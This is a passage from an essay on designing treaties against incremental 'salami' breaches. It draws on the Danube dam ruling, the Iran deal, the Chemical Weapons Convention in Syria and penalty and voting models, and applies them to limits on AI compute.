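Courts have occasionally ruled on such questions outside arms control. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to dam the Danube together, but Hungary stopped its share of the work. In November 1991 Czechoslovakia began building a substitute that would divert the river on its own territory. Hungary announced in May 1992 that it was ending the treaty, and Czechoslovakia diverted the river that October. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that the diversion had broken the treaty but that the construction leading up to it had not, so Hungary had given its notice too early.

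Under that ruling, a state may see exactly where a series of preparations is heading and still have no breach to rely on until the last of them. Drafters who want to allow an earlier response have to prohibit the preparations, as the draft AI treaty tries to do by restricting research and requiring approval before training.

### Combining a number with judgement

Negotiators can set a limit well below the level that worries them, so that a state staying just under it does little harm. The Iran deal's limits, for example, left Iran about a year from having enough uranium for a bomb. But small excesses over a cautious limit are also nearly harmless, so the other parties have a good reason to forgive each one, and the margin can disappear a little at a time. In AI, better algorithms would use up the margin even if everyone complied.

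The parties also have to agree roughly where the danger lies. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports experiments in which players had to jointly contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Cooperation was almost assured when they knew how much was needed, even if they were unsure how large the loss would be, but it collapsed when they did not know the amount. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the degree of uncertainty and found that behaviour differed markedly above and below a certain level. The players in the first experiments did not know these were about climate, so the results may well carry over to AI, where nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous. However, the players faced no penalty for breaking their word. A treaty with a penalty gives each party a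 known point to avoid, even if the real danger point is unknown.

**Cumulative counting** requires a set period for adding up the steps. Suppose an agreement caps an activity at 100 and allows a response once the excesses in any 12 months total more than 15. A state that exceeds the cap by 4 three times a year never triggers the response, because its 12-month total stays at 12, yet its excesses add up to 60 over five years. If the total never resets, one early accident leaves an honest party permanently close to the trigger. The parties also need a common unit for steps of different kinds. Breakout time served as that unit for Iran, but it rested on assumptions that experts could dispute. For AI, the parties would still need judgement to decide how much extra compute a 20 per cent improvement in training methods is worth.

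With **graded penalties**, a government can answer a small breach without using up its strongest threat. Their weakness is that a slight breach brings only a small penalty. In the earlier example, the standard's line might lie anywhere from 60 to 140. If the penalty grows by 1 for each unit beyond the line, the state goes all the way to 140, because wherever the line turns out to be, the penalty only cancels what the state gained beyond it, and the state keeps everything it gained up to the line. If the penalty grows by 2 for each unit, the state stops at 100. Calfee and Craswell derive the general rule that the penalty for each unit should equal the harm from that unit divided by the chance of punishment at the desired level. Here that chance is 50 per cent, so the penalty must grow twice as fast as the harm.

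Small penalties must also be worth imposing. In *Salami Tactics*, Maass's model has the rival let a step pass when

*r* > *v*(*i* + *x*)

where *r* is the cost of retaliating, *v* the chance that retaliation reverses the step, *i* the loss from the step and *x* the further losses the rival expects. Suppose *v* is 50 per cent, *i* is 3 and *x* is 9. The right-hand side is then 6, so the rival will use a response that costs it 5 but not one that costs 10. Maass accordingly recommends preparing cheaper, non-military penalties, including some against unrelated interests. But a cheaper response may also be less likely to work. If the chance of reversing the step falls to 25 per cent, the right-hand side falls to 3, and even the response that costs 5 is no longer worthwhile.

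Drafters can also back a number or a list with a general clause to cover what they failed to foresee, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does and as the EU does with its power to designate models below its compute threshold. Somebody still has to invoke the clause, and in Syria it covered the use of chlorine but did not remove the chemical itself. A general clause can also cover too much. In 1998 Congress banned any "technology" or "service" designed mainly to break the copy protection on films and music. Congress had physical decoding boxes in mind, but courts applied the ban to software and even to web links, which raised free speech questions that Congress had not expected. A government that fears such overreach may refuse to accept a general clause in a treaty.

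In the last design, **an independent body** establishes the facts and the parties decide how to respond. The OPCW's first investigators in Syria could report whether chlorine had been used, but not who had used it. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint body with the OPCW to identify those responsible, and by late 2016 it had attributed three chlorine attacks to the Syrian government. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017, and Russia blocked the renewal of the body's mandate later that year. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, where no state has a veto, then voted to let the OPCW assign responsibility itself. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty that Russia could not prevent.

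How the parties vote on a response also affects deterrence. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models a coalition that fixes its voting rule in advance and an adversary that takes that rule into account when deciding whether to attack. Suppose three governments vote on whether a state has broken the limit of 100 in the earlier example. Each recognises a real breach 80 per cent of the time, mistakes lawful conduct for a breach 10 per cent of the time, and errs independently of the others. The penalty is 50, and the state would gain 40 by going from 100 units to 140.

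| Votes needed | Chance of penalising a real breach | Chance of penalising lawful conduct | Expected penalty added by breaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 27% | 36 |
| Two | 90% | 3% | 43 |
| Three | 51% | 0.1% | 26 |

Only the majority rule deters the breach, because it is the only rule under which the added penalty exceeds 40. Unanimity lets too many breaches go unpunished. If a single vote is enough to penalise, as under snapback, the coalition almost never misses a breach, but it penalises an innocent state so often that complying loses much of its value. A good fact-finding body would reduce both kinds of error. But if all three governments rely on the same report, they will make the same mistakes, and requiring more votes will no longer correct them.
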